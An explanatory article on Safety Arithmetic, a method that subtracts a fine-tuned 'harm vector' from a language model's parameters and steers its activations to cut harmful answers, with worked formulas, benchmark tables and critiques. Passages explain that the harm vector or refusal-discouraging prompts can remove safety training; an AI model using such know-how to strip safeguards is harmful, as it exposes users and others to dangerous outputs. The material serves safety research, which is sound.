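# Safety Arithmetic: making a language model safer by correcting its parameters and activations

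## What Safety Arithmetic does and the methods it builds on

Safety Arithmetic is a method for making a large language model give fewer harmful answers without retraining it. It subtracts one set of numbers from the model's stored values and adds another to the values the model computes while it answers. Hazra, Layek and colleagues proposed the method in *Safety Arithmetic* (2024) and presented it that November at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. Most of the method's parts come from earlier work, some of which addressed quite different problems.

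### How safety training weakens

Companies that release chat models train them to refuse harmful requests, usually by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Users can get past this training with wordings known as jailbreaks, and further training can weaken its effect, even unintentionally.

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, measured how further training damages the safety of Llama-2-7B-chat, a chat model from Meta. As released, the model gave harmful answers to about 2% of a set of 550 harmful questions. The researchers then fine-tuned it, which means they continued its training on a smaller, specialised dataset. They tested five ordinary datasets: general instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, computer code, and school mathematics. On average, harmful answers rose to 22% when fine-tuning could change the whole model, and to 34% when it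 trained only a small number of added values to save computation. With the second method, code raised the rate most, to 46%.

Researchers in 2026 take this weakening as established and study its causes. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites evidence that harmless examples do more damage when they resemble harmful data in the model's internal representations. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations, including that safety training mainly shapes the first few words of an answer and that it occupies only a sparse part of the model. Either would make safety training easy to overwrite.

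Editing changes a model much less than fine-tuning does. A method such as ROME updates an outdated fact by rewriting a few of the model's stored values so that it gives a new answer to one question. To test how a single edit affects safety, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*, edited Llama-2-7B-chat with one question and answer on a sensitive topic, then asked it other questions on the same topic. On average, the edit changed the model's answer from acceptable to unethical for 33% of those questions. The figure was about 14% for questions on other topics, and about 13% for the 13-billion-parameter version of the model.

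Those figures count only the answers that got worse. In an older question set the researchers also used, 8.6% of the answers on science and technology turned unethical, but the total unethical share stayed at 29.9% because just as many answers improved. On the sensitive topics, the total unethical share roughly doubled, from 28% to 59%. But the edits contained harmful material, so the study does not show that correcting a date or the name of a capital makes a model unsafe. The same researchers collected about forty harmless edits for Safety Arithmetic to test something closer to that case.

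### Three kinds of model

Hazra and colleagues sort models into three kinds by how people use them, and try to protect all three with one method. A *base model* is a chat model used as released. They test Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. A *fine-tuned model* has had further training for a task, and they test two models for mathematics and one for code. An *edited model* is Llama-2-7B-chat after ROME has changed one of its answers.

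In the Safety Arithmetic paper, a "base" model is one that has already been through safety training. Elsewhere in the field, the term usually means a model that has only been pretrained, which continues text and has never learned to refuse anything. Any improvement on a base model in this paper therefore adds to the safety its developers trained in, whereas some of the improvement on a fine-tuned or edited model may restore safety lost through fine-tuning or editing.

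### Parameters and activations

A language model is a fixed calculation with adjustable constants called *parameters*, about 7 billion of them in the models above. Training sets their values, which then stay the same whatever the user types.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model has a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token. These lists are the *activations*, or hidden states. They depend on the text, so the model computes them again for each new input.

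A developer can alter a model's behaviour by changing its parameters or its activations. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to a landscape and each answer to a path across it. Fine-tuning reshapes the land, while changing the activations, which researchers call steering, deflects the path. A developer changes the parameters once and saves the result, and the new model takes no more computation to run than the old one. However, the change applies to every later answer, including answers that have nothing to do with safety. Steering leaves the saved model unchanged, and an operator can strengthen it, weaken it or switch it off between requests, but it adds a little computation for each token.

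The linear representation hypothesis is the usual justification for expecting that adding a list of numbers to an activation should have a sensible effect. It holds that a model encodes concepts such as sentiment or truthfulness as directions in the space of its activations, so moving along a direction gives more or less of the concept. Ostermann and colleagues rely on a weaker version, in which the pattern holds approximately and often enough to be useful. They cite work showing that some of the stronger claims become empty under looser assumptions.

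### Task vectors

The parameter side of Safety Arithmetic begins with Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Take a model with parameters θ_pre, fine-tune it on some task, and call the new parameters θ_ft. The *task vector* is the difference, entry by entry:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

Adding the task vector τ, multiplied by a number λ that sets the strength, to a model with the same architecture pushes that model towards the task. With λ = 1, adding the vector to the original model reproduces the fine-tuned one. Subtracting the vector from the original model moves it in the opposite direction, away from the task.

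That suggests an unwanted behavior can be removed by training a copy of the model to show more of it, then subtracting what the copy learned. The authors tested this on GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model. Fine-tuning it on online comments that had scored high for toxicity raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model reduced the original model's share to 0.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

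Three comparisons support this result. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect, so the improvement depends on the vector's direction. Training the model directly to do badly on toxic text eliminated toxic outputs but raised perplexity above ten billion, which made the model unusable. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments reduced the share of toxic outputs to 1.8%, but subtraction reduced it further and with slightly lower perplexity.

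The model's other abilities may survive the subtraction partly because task vectors for different tasks tend to lie nearly at right angles to each other, as Ilharco and colleagues found in image models. If harm and arithmetic occupy nearly separate directions, subtracting the harm vector can leave arithmetic mostly intact. The experiment made it plausible that subtraction would work on a modern chat model, but didn't establish it, because GPT-2 Large had no safety training and producing rude text is a different problem from helping someone with a dangerous request.

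### RESTA, the nearest predecessor

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria applied the idea to chat models in February 2024, in the same paper that measured the damage from fine-tuning. Their method, RESTA (Restoring Safety through Task Arithmetic), treats fine-tuning as a useful shift towards the new task plus an unwanted shift away from safety. It adds a *safety vector* to cancel the unwanted shift. Poria also co-wrote Safety Arithmetic.

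That vector is hard to find. Safety training usually teaches helpfulness at the same time, so subtracting a model without safety training from the same model with it would give a vector that contains both. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, which removed its safety and left its helpfulness largely intact. They then subtracted the fine-tuned model from the original to get the safety vector.

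They added half of the vector to each fine-tuned model. In some runs they also applied DARE, which drops a random share of the changes made by fine-tuning and scales up the rest. Across three existing sets of harmful questions, the average share of harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% for models fine-tuned by training only a small number of parameters, and from 9.2% to 1.5% for fully fine-tuned models. Task performance fell by about 2.4% and 0.5%, respectively.

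Safety Arithmetic corrects a model's parameters in much the same way as RESTA. Its *harm vector* is the damaged copy minus the original, which is RESTA's safety vector with its sign reversed, so subtracting the harm vector is equivalent to adding the safety vector. Unlike RESTA, Hazra and colleagues' method trims the vector before using it, also corrects the activations, and is applied to base and edited models as well as fine-tuned ones. RESTA restores what fine-tuning removed, but a base model has had no such loss. Subtracting a harm vector therefore pushes it beyond the point where its makers stopped, and there is less reason to be sure that its other abilities will be unharmed.

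### Trimming

The trimming comes from *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023), a method for combining several fine-tuned models into one that can do all their tasks. Simply averaging the models works poorly because their changes interfere with each other. A parameter that is important in one model may have barely changed in the others, so averaging dilutes the important change. Two models may also have moved the same parameter in opposite directions.

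TIES-merging deals with this in three steps. It first trims each task vector, keeping only the largest entries and setting the rest to zero. It then chooses, for each parameter, the sign with the larger total magnitude across the task vectors. Finally, it averages only the entries with that sign. On language tasks, the merged models beat the strongest competing method by an average of 2.3 percentage points.

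Safety Arithmetic borrows only the first step. It has a single harm vector, so there are no conflicting signs to settle. In a preliminary experiment on eleven fine-tuned models, Yadav and colleagues kept only the largest 20% of the entries in each task vector and performance stayed about the same, so most of what fine-tuning changes is apparently dispensable. If that is also true of a harm vector, a developer could remove most of the harm by subtracting a small part of the vector, which would disturb far less of the model. This is an extrapolation, because the TIES experiments tested whether adding a trimmed vector preserves a skill, not whether subtracting it removes one.

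Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) later tested TIES-merging and other methods in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. They merged publicly available versions of four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and found that only plain task arithmetic gave reliable gains, generally below 1%. Models merged with TIES stayed close to the original. I would not conclude much about Safety Arithmetic from this.

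Hitit and colleagues ran TIES at a tenth of the strength they used for task arithmetic, and that alone would keep the merged models near their starting point. They also combined several vectors, whereas Safety Arithmetic subtracts one.

### In-context vectors

The activation step in Safety Arithmetic builds on in-context learning, in which a language model usually follows the pattern of a few worked examples in its prompt. In 2023 Sheng Liu and colleagues proposed replacing the examples with a vector. They ran the model on contrasting examples of a behaviour, extracted a direction from the differences between the activations, and added this *in-context vector* to the activations while the model generated text. It worked best when they added it at every layer.

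In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) independently tested in-context vectors on Llama-2-7B-chat. They compared them with function vectors, which come from a few model components that researchers first identify as responsible for a task. In-context vectors did better at broad shifts in behaviour, such as making a toxic sentence polite, but function vectors did better on all four precise tasks, which included naming a country's capital.

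Refusing harmful requests looks more like a broad shift than a precise task, which supports the choice Hazra and colleagues made. They pair a safe and a harmful answer to the same question and compute an *in-context safety vector* from the differences. But Brumley and colleagues also found that vectors built with this technique had very different effects depending on the examples used, even when the number of examples and the strength were the same. Applying a vector too strongly made the text degenerate, and the strength at which this happened varied widely between tasks.

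### The two stages and the three claims

Safety Arithmetic combines these parts in two stages. *Harm Direction Removal* subtracts a trimmed harm vector from the parameters. *Safe-Align* then adds the in-context safety vector to the activations during each answer. Hazra and colleagues call the method training-free. The protected model needs no training, but obtaining the harm vector requires fine-tuning a copy on harmful answers.

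The main measure in Safety Arithmetic is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests to which the model gives an answer that GPT-4 judges harmful. A lower rate is safer. Many of the "attacks" are plain questions with no trick in the wording. A model that refused everything would score zero, so the paper also measures *over-refusal*, which it calls over-safety. This is the share of harmless but dangerous-looking questions that the model declines to answer, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

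The authors claim that their corrected models give fewer harmful answers, keep their general ability, and refuse fewer harmless questions. The last claim is surprising, because one would expect pushing a model towards safe answers to make it more cautious about harmless questions too.

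## Computing and applying the two corrections

Harm Direction Removal comes first, and Safe-Align then runs inside the corrected model.

### Stage one: subtracting the harm vector

The procedure starts with a chat model whose parameters are θ_b and a set of harmful questions with compliant answers, which also supplies one of the paper's test sets. Hazra and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the model on this set with LLaMA-Factory, an open-source training toolkit, letting every parameter change. If the copy ends up with parameters θ_H, the harm vector is

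τ = θ_H − θ_b

The harm vector has one entry per parameter, so about 7 billion. Trimming then keeps the largest k percent by absolute size:

τ′_i = τ_i if |τ_i| is among the largest k percent, and 0 otherwise

Hazra and colleagues set k to 10 after comparing several values, which leaves about 700 million entries. Finally they subtract the trimmed vector, multiplied by a strength λ, from the parameters θ_t of the model they want to protect:

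θ_new = θ_t − λτ′

For a base model, θ_t is θ_b. For a fine-tuned model, θ_t already contains the new skill before the subtraction.

Suppose a model has five parameters and the harm vector is (0.02, −0.30, 0.01, 0.05, −0.04). Keeping the top 20 percent of entries leaves only −0.30. If the second parameter was 0.50 in the original model, harmful fine-tuning lowered it to 0.20. With λ = 2, the corrected value is 0.50 − 2 × (−0.30) = 1.10, and the other four parameters don't change.

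The corrected value of 1.10 is therefore on the opposite side of the original 0.50 from the harmful copy's value, and twice as far away. Fine-tuning showed what happens when this parameter drops by 0.30, but nobody trained a model with the parameter at 1.10. The method relies on the model behaving roughly linearly over that distance.

The distance is large compared with earlier work. Hazra and colleagues use a λ between 2 and 3, whereas RESTA added half of its vector. The two multipliers are not quite comparable, because trimming also shortens the vector. If the entries followed a bell curve, the largest 10% would carry about 66% of the vector's length, so a λ of 2 to 3 would move the model by 1.3 to 2.0 times the length of the full harm vector. That is still around three or four times as far as RESTA went, and only a tenth of the parameters change.

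It is not entirely clear how the authors chose these strengths. The main text says the method needs no search over settings, but an appendix says the values were "determined empirically". This matters to anyone applying the method to a new model, who needs to know whether to reuse these values or search for new ones.

### The variant for edited models

ROME confines its edit to a single layer, and Hazra and colleagues limit the correction to match. They multiply the trimmed harm vector by a mask m, which is 1 for parameters in the edited layer and in the layers directly before and after it, and 0 everywhere else:

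θ_new = θ_edit − λ(m ⊙ τ′)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If the surviving entries were spread evenly over Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, the mask would let about 1% of the model's parameters change, instead of 10%.

Limiting the correction to parameters near the edit should protect the model's other abilities, and it fits the idea that the damage is concentrated there. But the harm vector comes from fine-tuning on harmful answers, which has no particular connection with the edited layer, so the mask only keeps the part of a general correction that happens to be nearby. A developer can compute the harm vector for Llama-2-7B-chat once and use it on any number of edited copies.

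### Stage two: adding the in-context safety vector

Safe-Align needs about 30 harmful questions, each with a safe answer and a harmful one. The developer runs the model on each question paired with each of its two answers and records the last token's activation at every layer. In models of this type, a token's activation depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole answer.

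Joined end to end, the activations from all layers make one long list for each text. In Llama-2-7B, with 4,096 numbers per layer, the list has 131,072 entries. Subtracting the harmful answer's list from the safe answer's gives a difference d_i for each pair, and the in-context safety vector is the direction v, of length 1, that maximises

J(v) = (1/N) Σ (v · d_i)²

where N is the number of pairs. The dot product v · d_i measures how far the i-th pair differs along v, so J is large when the pairs differ strongly along that direction. Statisticians call the result the first principal direction of the differences.

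While the model answers, the operator adds each layer's segment of the vector, v_l, to the activation h_l of every token, and then restores the activation's old length:

h* = h_l + αv_l

h_new = h* × ‖h_l‖ / ‖h*‖

The double bars stand for length. Hazra and colleagues use α = 0.12. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, (3, 4), so its length is 5, and the safety direction is (1, 0). Adding 0.12 times the direction gives (3.12, 4), whose length is about 5.07. Scaling back to length 5 gives about (3.08, 3.94). The activation has turned about one degree towards the safety direction without growing, so later layers still receive inputs at the scale they received in training.

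That example assumes the segment for each layer has length 1, which the paper does not specify. The effect of α = 0.12 depends on how the vector and the activation are scaled. If the joined vector has length 1 instead, its 32 segments have an average length of about 0.18, and α = 0.12 adds only 0.02 at a typical layer. An implementation could also shrink the activation to length 1 before adding the vector, which would move the same toy activation to about (3.34, 3.72), a turn of five degrees.

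Independent evidence supports steering at every layer. When Brumley and colleagues added in-context vectors at only one, two or four middle layers of Llama-2-7B-chat, the steering was weaker in each case. They also searched for the best strength and number of examples separately for each task, whereas Safety Arithmetic uses one α throughout.

Finding a single direction across all the layers is more doubtful. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that an attempt to follow this part of Sheng Liu and colleagues' recipe gave near-random performance on the paper's own tasks. This doesn't refute the recipe, because those tasks used a different way of inserting the vector and Brumley and colleagues did get useful steering from the recipe on a chat model, but it suggests that the recipe may not transfer well.

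### Which way the vector points

The formula for J squares each dot product, so J(v) and J(−v) are always equal. Maximizing J therefore doesn't determine whether the vector points from harmful to safe or from safe to harmful. With the wrong sign, stage two would push every answer towards the harmful examples.

A reversed vector is easy to correct. *EasySteer* (2025), which describes a software framework for steering, projects the positive and negative examples onto the direction and compares their averages. If the positive examples score lower, it reverses the vector. The Safety Arithmetic paper doesn't state such a rule. The researchers would probably have noticed a reversed vector, since it would have made harmful answers more common, but someone working only from the formulas has to add this check.

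Centring is a subtler problem. Standard software for principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average from the data before it looks for the direction of greatest spread. Write μ for the average difference between safe and harmful answers, and C for the covariance matrix, which records how the individual differences scatter around that average. Then

J(v) = vᵀCv + (v · μ)²

Centred PCA maximises only the first term. The second term contains the average shift from harmful to safe, which the method is meant to find.

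Centring can change the result completely, even with only two pairs. Suppose their differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1). In both pairs, "safe" lies 3 units along the first axis, and the pairs differ slightly along the second. The objective J equals 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so it is largest in the direction (1, 0) or, equally, (−1, 0). Centring subtracts the average, (3, 0), and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The principal direction is then (0, 1), at right angles to the shift that both pairs share.

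*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) raises this objection to PCA-based steering in general. If every safe activation differs from its harmful partner by exactly the same vector, the differences have no variance and their principal component is undefined. Steering ought to be easiest in this case. The objection applies to the centred version, whereas maximising J as Hazra and colleagues write it would recover the shared vector exactly, apart from its sign.

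Reversing some of the differences before running standard PCA software avoids this problem. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) reverses half of the differences from its 4,000 pairs, runs PCA on all of them, and flips the result if it points the wrong way. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) multiplies each difference by +1 or −1 at random. Reversing a difference does not affect its square, so J stays the same, but the reversed and unreversed differences largely cancel in the average, so centring removes little. With 30 pairs and random signs, centring removes about a thirtieth of J on average.

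The average difference μ can also replace the PCA direction as the steering vector. Im and Li prove that μ minimises the mean squared distance between the steered harmful activations and their safe partners. μ also has a definite sign, and its length comes from the data. Im and Li compared the methods on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, steering at one layer, with two-option questions about seven behaviours. The average difference was more accurate than PCA of the differences on all seven, scoring 90% against 64% on the refusal questions.

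That is a wide gap on the behaviour closest to Safe-Align's purpose, but PCA is not always worse. *EasySteer* compares the two methods, using PCA with the sign check, on questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods. On the multiple-choice version, PCA raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 50.6% to 62.7%, while the average difference raised it to 56.8%. On a smaller Qwen model, the average difference did slightly better. These results suggest that the quality of the pairs and the details of the computation matter at least as much as the choice between the two formulas.

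Safe-Align computes its principal direction from only about 30 pairs, in 131,072 dimensions. If the differences between the pairs mostly agree, uncentred PCA will give nearly the same vector as averaging them. If they vary widely, the principal direction may reflect the topics or lengths of a few answers more than their safety.

Hazra and colleagues released their code as a set of Jupyter notebooks, last updated in January 2025. One notebook runs the full method on base and fine-tuned models, and another runs it on edited models. Others run stage one alone, with or without trimming. A user can test stage two alone by giving the main notebooks a model that has not been through stage one. The published formulas do not determine the sign, centring or scale of the vector, so anyone reproducing the paper's numbers needs to take these from the notebooks.

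### Which harm vector fits WizardMath

Entry-by-entry subtraction requires two models with the same architecture. It also makes sense only if each entry plays a similar role in both, which in practice means that the models descend from a common parent. These requirements are no problem for Llama-2-7B-chat and its edited copies, but they are for WizardMath-7B, one of the two mathematics models in the paper.

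The versions of WizardMath have different base models. Xinference's *wizardmath-v1.0*, a catalogue page for model-serving software, lists the first version as a fine-tuned Llama 2. The later version's official page, WizardLMTeam's *WizardMath-7B-V1.1*, is tagged "mistral", and its model card, WizardLM's *WizardMath* (2023), lists Mistral-7B as the base model. The card gives a score of 83.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Hazra and colleagues report 82.0%, which fits the later version.

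A harm vector from Llama-2-7B-chat cannot be applied to Mistral-7B because the two models' matrices differ in size. The inner layers that process each token are 11,008 numbers wide in Llama-2-7B and 14,336 in Mistral-7B, so their entries cannot be matched up.

Hazra and colleagues also test Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and a harm vector made from that model would have the right shape to subtract from WizardMath. The two models are related, but they were trained differently, and neither is the other's starting point. The vector might still transfer well. RESTA does not settle whether it would, because its vector came from the same chat model that the researchers had fine-tuned. The safest choice would be to fine-tune WizardMath itself, or its exact parent, on the harmful answers. Hazra and colleagues do not say which harm vector they used, so their WizardMath result is harder to interpret than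 the others, and a reader cannot tell whether it shows that a harm vector transfers between related models.

Stage two has no such difficulty, because a developer can compute the safety vector from the activations of whichever model is to be protected.

### What the method costs

Besides "training-free", Hazra and colleagues also use the label "test-time" alignment, meaning alignment that happens while a model answers. Both labels fit Safe-Align well, because it computes its vector with only a few dozen passes through the model and no training, and it acts during each answer.

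Neither label fits stage one, because making the harm vector takes a full fine-tuning run for every family of models, and the subtraction happens before deployment. One common method of full fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the values, their updates and the optimiser's records. That is about 112 gigabytes for 7 billion parameters, more than a single 80-gigabyte processor holds. The files of WizardMath-7B-V1.1 take up only 14.5 gigabytes, so a developer who can easily run a model may lack the hardware to make its harm vector.

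One harm vector can serve many descendants of the same model, so the work per model may become small, which partly supports the labels. But "training-free" is misleading, because a user cannot apply the method to a new model straight away.

This usage continues in *ProSocialAlign* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers. *ProSocialAlign* uses the same three formulas for stage one and adds a reward model that guides the choice of each word. It describes its method as working at test time "without retraining the base model" and leaving that model frozen. However, the method involves fine-tuning a harmful copy, and the third formula changes the base model's parameters. The researchers tested newer Llama and Mistral models than those in the 2024 paper, and each needed its own harmful copy.

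After the preparation, only stage two adds computation when the model runs. It performs a multiplication, an addition and a rescaling at each layer. For Llama-2-7B, this adds roughly a million arithmetic operations per token, less than a hundredth of a percent of the about 14 billion that the model itself needs.

The delay can be larger in practice, because software built to serve models quickly does not normally let an operator change activations partway through the model's computation. *EasySteer* addresses this by building steering into vLLM, a widely used serving program, and reports speeds 10.8 to 22.3 times those of earlier steering software.

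The method requires access to a model's parameters and to its activations while the model runs. A company can apply the method to its own models, and anyone with suitable hardware can apply it to a model with published parameters. A customer who has access to a model only through a chat window or a programming interface cannot apply either stage.

The untrimmed harm vector from stage one is itself dangerous, because adding it to the original chat model recreates the harmful copy exactly. A developer who publishes the vector to help others make their models safer also publishes a way to remove the safety training.

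## Testing whether harmful answers become rarer

Hazra and colleagues put harmful requests to each model before and after the correction, and counted the harmful answers. They used five existing question sets in full:

- DangerousQA: about 200 toxic questions written by an older OpenAI model
- AdvBench: 520 instructions on topics such as cybercrime, misinformation and threats
- HarmfulQA: about 1,960 questions across ten academic subjects
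- NicheHazardQA: 388 questions on six sensitive topics, including propaganda, cruelty and weapons technology
- HEx-PHI: 330 instructions in eleven prohibited categories, such as malware and fraud

The prompt told the model to provide only the answer to the question. GPT-4 then read the question and the answer, explained its assessment, and labeled the answer harmful or not harmful.

The attack success rate fell in all 35 combinations of model and question set. The table gives the percentages before and after both stages. LlamaMath is the second mathematics model, and EvolCodeAlpaca is the code model.

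| Model | AdvBench | DangerousQA | HarmfulQA | NicheHazardQA | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 19.81 → 6.15 | 8.50 → 4.50 | 23.99 → 6.76 | 31.55 → 5.69 | 42.42 → 11.82 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 60.96 → 24.23 | 59.00 → 23.50 | 49.73 → 34.25 | 41.09 → 34.29 | 54.55 → 35.15 |
| WizardMath | 79.62 → 37.69 | 76.50 → 50.00 | 63.03 → 27.51 | 62.30 → 32.47 | 77.27 → 20.00 |
| LlamaMath | 56.73 → 15.58 | 27.00 → 6.00 | 42.21 → 14.36 | 46.47 → 14.25 | 64.24 → 24.55 |
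| EvolCodeAlpaca | 92.19 → 51.54 | 82.00 → 47.00 | 65.97 → 34.63 | 66.23 → 38.30 | 81.21 → 65.76 |
| Llama-2, harmless edit | 25.19 → 5.96 | 13.50 → 4.00 | 25.18 → 1.12 | 38.43 → 2.09 | 43.64 → 6.97 |
| Llama-2, harmful edit | 21.92 → 6.15 | 14.50 → 5.00 | 26.83 → 1.12 | 46.90 → 3.05 | 45.45 → 7.27 |

Safety Arithmetic cut harmful answers from Llama-2 and LlamaMath by about two-thirds or more on most test sets. Its effect on the other models varied more. It cut Mistral's harmful answers by 60% on AdvBench but only 17% on NicheHazardQA. The corrected code model still gave harmful answers to more than half of the AdvBench requests.

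Some of the smaller differences could be chance. On DangerousQA, Llama-2 went from 17 harmful answers to 9, and the paper gives no error margins. AdvBench is also less varied than its size suggests. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted only 58 distinct behaviours among AdvBench's 520 instructions, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) uses a subset of 50 to avoid near-duplicates.

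The correction was weakest on weapons technology, a topic where a harmful answer could do a great deal of damage. In Llama-2, it cut the rate of harmful answers about hate speech and discrimination from 25% to 2.63%, but the rate for weapons technology only from 37.35% to 16.87%. Mistral's rate for weapons technology fell only slightly, from 60.24% to 55.42%.

### Edited models

The harmless edits come from NoIntentEdit, a set of about 40 questions and answers that Hazra and colleagues built for the paper. The questions range from how many hours adults should sleep to why some companies have diversity quotas. In one example, the researchers edited the model to give an ordinary answer about the long-term effects of bullying. The model had previously refused a question about using fear to control people, but after the edit it listed tactics.

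The harmless edits raised Llama-2's attack success rate on every set, by 1 to 7 percentage points. The researchers also made edits with unethical content, which raised the rate more on four of the five sets. On AdvBench, the rate was higher after the harmless edit (25.19% against 21.92%), so the effect of any one edit seems hard to predict.

The correction more than reversed the damage from editing, leaving the edited models safer than the corrected unedited model. On HarmfulQA, the corrected model with a harmless edit gave harmful answers 1.12% of the time, compared with 6.76% for the corrected unedited model, although the parameter correction for edited models changes only three layers.

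The paper does not explain this gap. It was already there after stage one, at 1.60% against 8.97%, so it probably comes from the parameter correction. Concentrating the correction in a few layers may work better, in which case it would be worth trying on unedited models too. The researchers may also have used different correction strengths for edited and unedited models. Or the correction may have damaged the edited models, which could lower the measured rate of harm because a judge looking for harm would rate garbled answers as safe. The paper's tests of general ability did not include edited models.

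### What each stage adds

Hazra and colleagues also ran each stage alone. These are the percentages for HarmfulQA, the largest set:

| Model | Untreated | Stage one, untrimmed | Stage one, trimmed | Safe-Align alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 23.99 | 24.39 | 8.97 | 20.01 | 6.76 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 49.73 | 51.22 | 39.04 | 45.66 | 34.25 |
| WizardMath | 63.03 | 38.93 | 42.42 | 68.26 | 27.51 |
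| LlamaMath | 42.21 | 24.87 | 15.78 | 36.82 | 14.36 |
| EvolCodeAlpaca | 65.97 | 38.71 | 37.15 | 61.33 | 34.63 |
| Llama-2, harmless edit | 25.18 | 11.04 | 1.60 | 19.12 | 1.12 |

Trimmed subtraction accounts for most of the reduction here, but Safe-Align matters more elsewhere. On DangerousQA, Safe-Align alone lowered Mistral's rate of harmful answers from 59% to 40%, while trimmed subtraction alone lowered it only to 52%. Using both lowered it to 23.5%, a larger drop than the sum of the two separate drops.

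Subtracting the whole harm vector, without trimming, slightly raised the base models' rate of harmful answers in most tests. Across Llama-2 and Mistral on five datasets, nine of the ten rates rose, by at most about 3 percentage points. On AdvBench, Llama-2's rate rose from 19.81% to 21.73%.

This is odd, because the whole vector contains the trimmed one. The paper gives a single range of strengths for all its experiments, and at those strengths the whole vector should change the model more. Perhaps the many small entries cancel the benefit of the large ones, or the researchers subtracted the whole vector at a lower strength.

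Untrimmed subtraction can work on a chat model. In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried it on the same version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, but they made the harmful copy from different data and trained only a small number of added values. After the subtraction, the model complied with 3.75% of plain harmful requests. The failure in the Safety Arithmetic paper is therefore probably due more to how Hazra and colleagues made or scaled their vector than to the lack of trimming.

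The results for Safe-Align on WizardMath are also puzzling. Used alone, it raised the rate of harmful answers on HarmfulQA from 63.03% to 68.26%, or roughly 100 more answers. It also raised the rates on DangerousQA and NicheHazardQA, and left the AdvBench rate unchanged. But when used after stage one, Safe-Align lowered the HarmfulQA rate from 42.42% to 27.51%.

The two runs used different safety vectors because stage one changes the activations that the vector is computed from. The first vector may have pointed in an unhelpful direction or even had the wrong sign, which the published formula does not rule out.

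*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) suggests how this could happen. Earlier researchers had found a *refusal direction* in chat models by comparing the activations for harmful and harmless requests. Pushing the activations along this direction makes a model refuse more. Li and colleagues built vectors for traits with no obvious link to refusal, such as openness and sycophancy, and measured how much each one overlapped with the refusal direction.

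In five of the six models Li and colleagues tested, vectors that pointed along the refusal direction tended to lower the attack success rate, and those that pointed against it tended to raise it. For Llama-2-7B-chat, the correlation between a vector's overlap with the refusal direction and its effect on the rate was −0.93. But when they removed the overlapping part from the vectors, the effects on Llama-2 shrank by only about a quarter, so overlap with this direction is not the whole cause.

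One possible explanation for both results is that WizardMath's first safety vector pointed partly against its refusal direction, while the vector computed after stage one did not. However, nobody has reported how much WizardMath's safety vectors overlap with its refusal direction, and Li and colleagues used a different kind of steering vector, made by averaging differences.

### Why the starting rates are so high

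Other researchers have found Llama-2-7B-chat to be much safer than it appears in this paper. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the model the same 520 AdvBench instructions and found 99.8% of its answers safe, which leaves about one harmful answer. Hazra and colleagues found 103 harmful answers from the uncorrected model and 32 from their corrected one, which is still far more than the uncorrected model gave in the other test.

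Results on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, are similar. Mazeika and colleagues found that untreated Llama-2 complied with 0.8% of the HarmBench text requests when asked directly. In the Safety Arithmetic paper, Llama-2 still gave harmful answers to 8.18% of HarmBench requests after both corrections.

Measured rates of harmful answers differ between papers partly because the papers use different judges. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a Mistral-7B model complied with 46% of direct requests according to a judge that counted partly harmful answers, but only 16% according to a rule-based one. The measured rate also depends on answer length. Mazeika and colleagues showed that changing how many tokens a model may generate could move it by up to 30 percentage points when a program judged answers by searching for certain phrases.

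But a stricter judge can't easily explain a gap as large as the one for Llama-2. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the model refused 99.4% of the AdvBench requests outright. Even a strict judge would find little harmful in a refusal, so Llama-2 must have behaved differently in the two tests.

The most likely reason is the instruction to give only the answer, which discourages refusals because a refusal doesn't answer the question. If this explains the gap, the instruction worked at least as well as many deliberate jailbreaks. When Wang and colleagues rewrote the AdvBench requests with six jailbreak techniques, 13.5% of Llama-2's answers were harmful. Other details of the setup, such as the prompt format, could also have contributed.

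The comparison before and after the correction is still fair if the researchers used the same prompt both times. But it measures how well the correction protects a model when the prompt discourages refusal. Llama-2 would almost never give harmful answers to plain requests even without the correction, so people who use it that way would gain little.

The results for Mistral are more informative because the correction reduced a problem that ordinary users would also encounter. Its developers had not trained it specifically for safety, and its starting rate of harmful answers on AdvBench, 60.96%, is not so far from the 46% that Mazeika and colleagues measured on HarmBench's standard requests.

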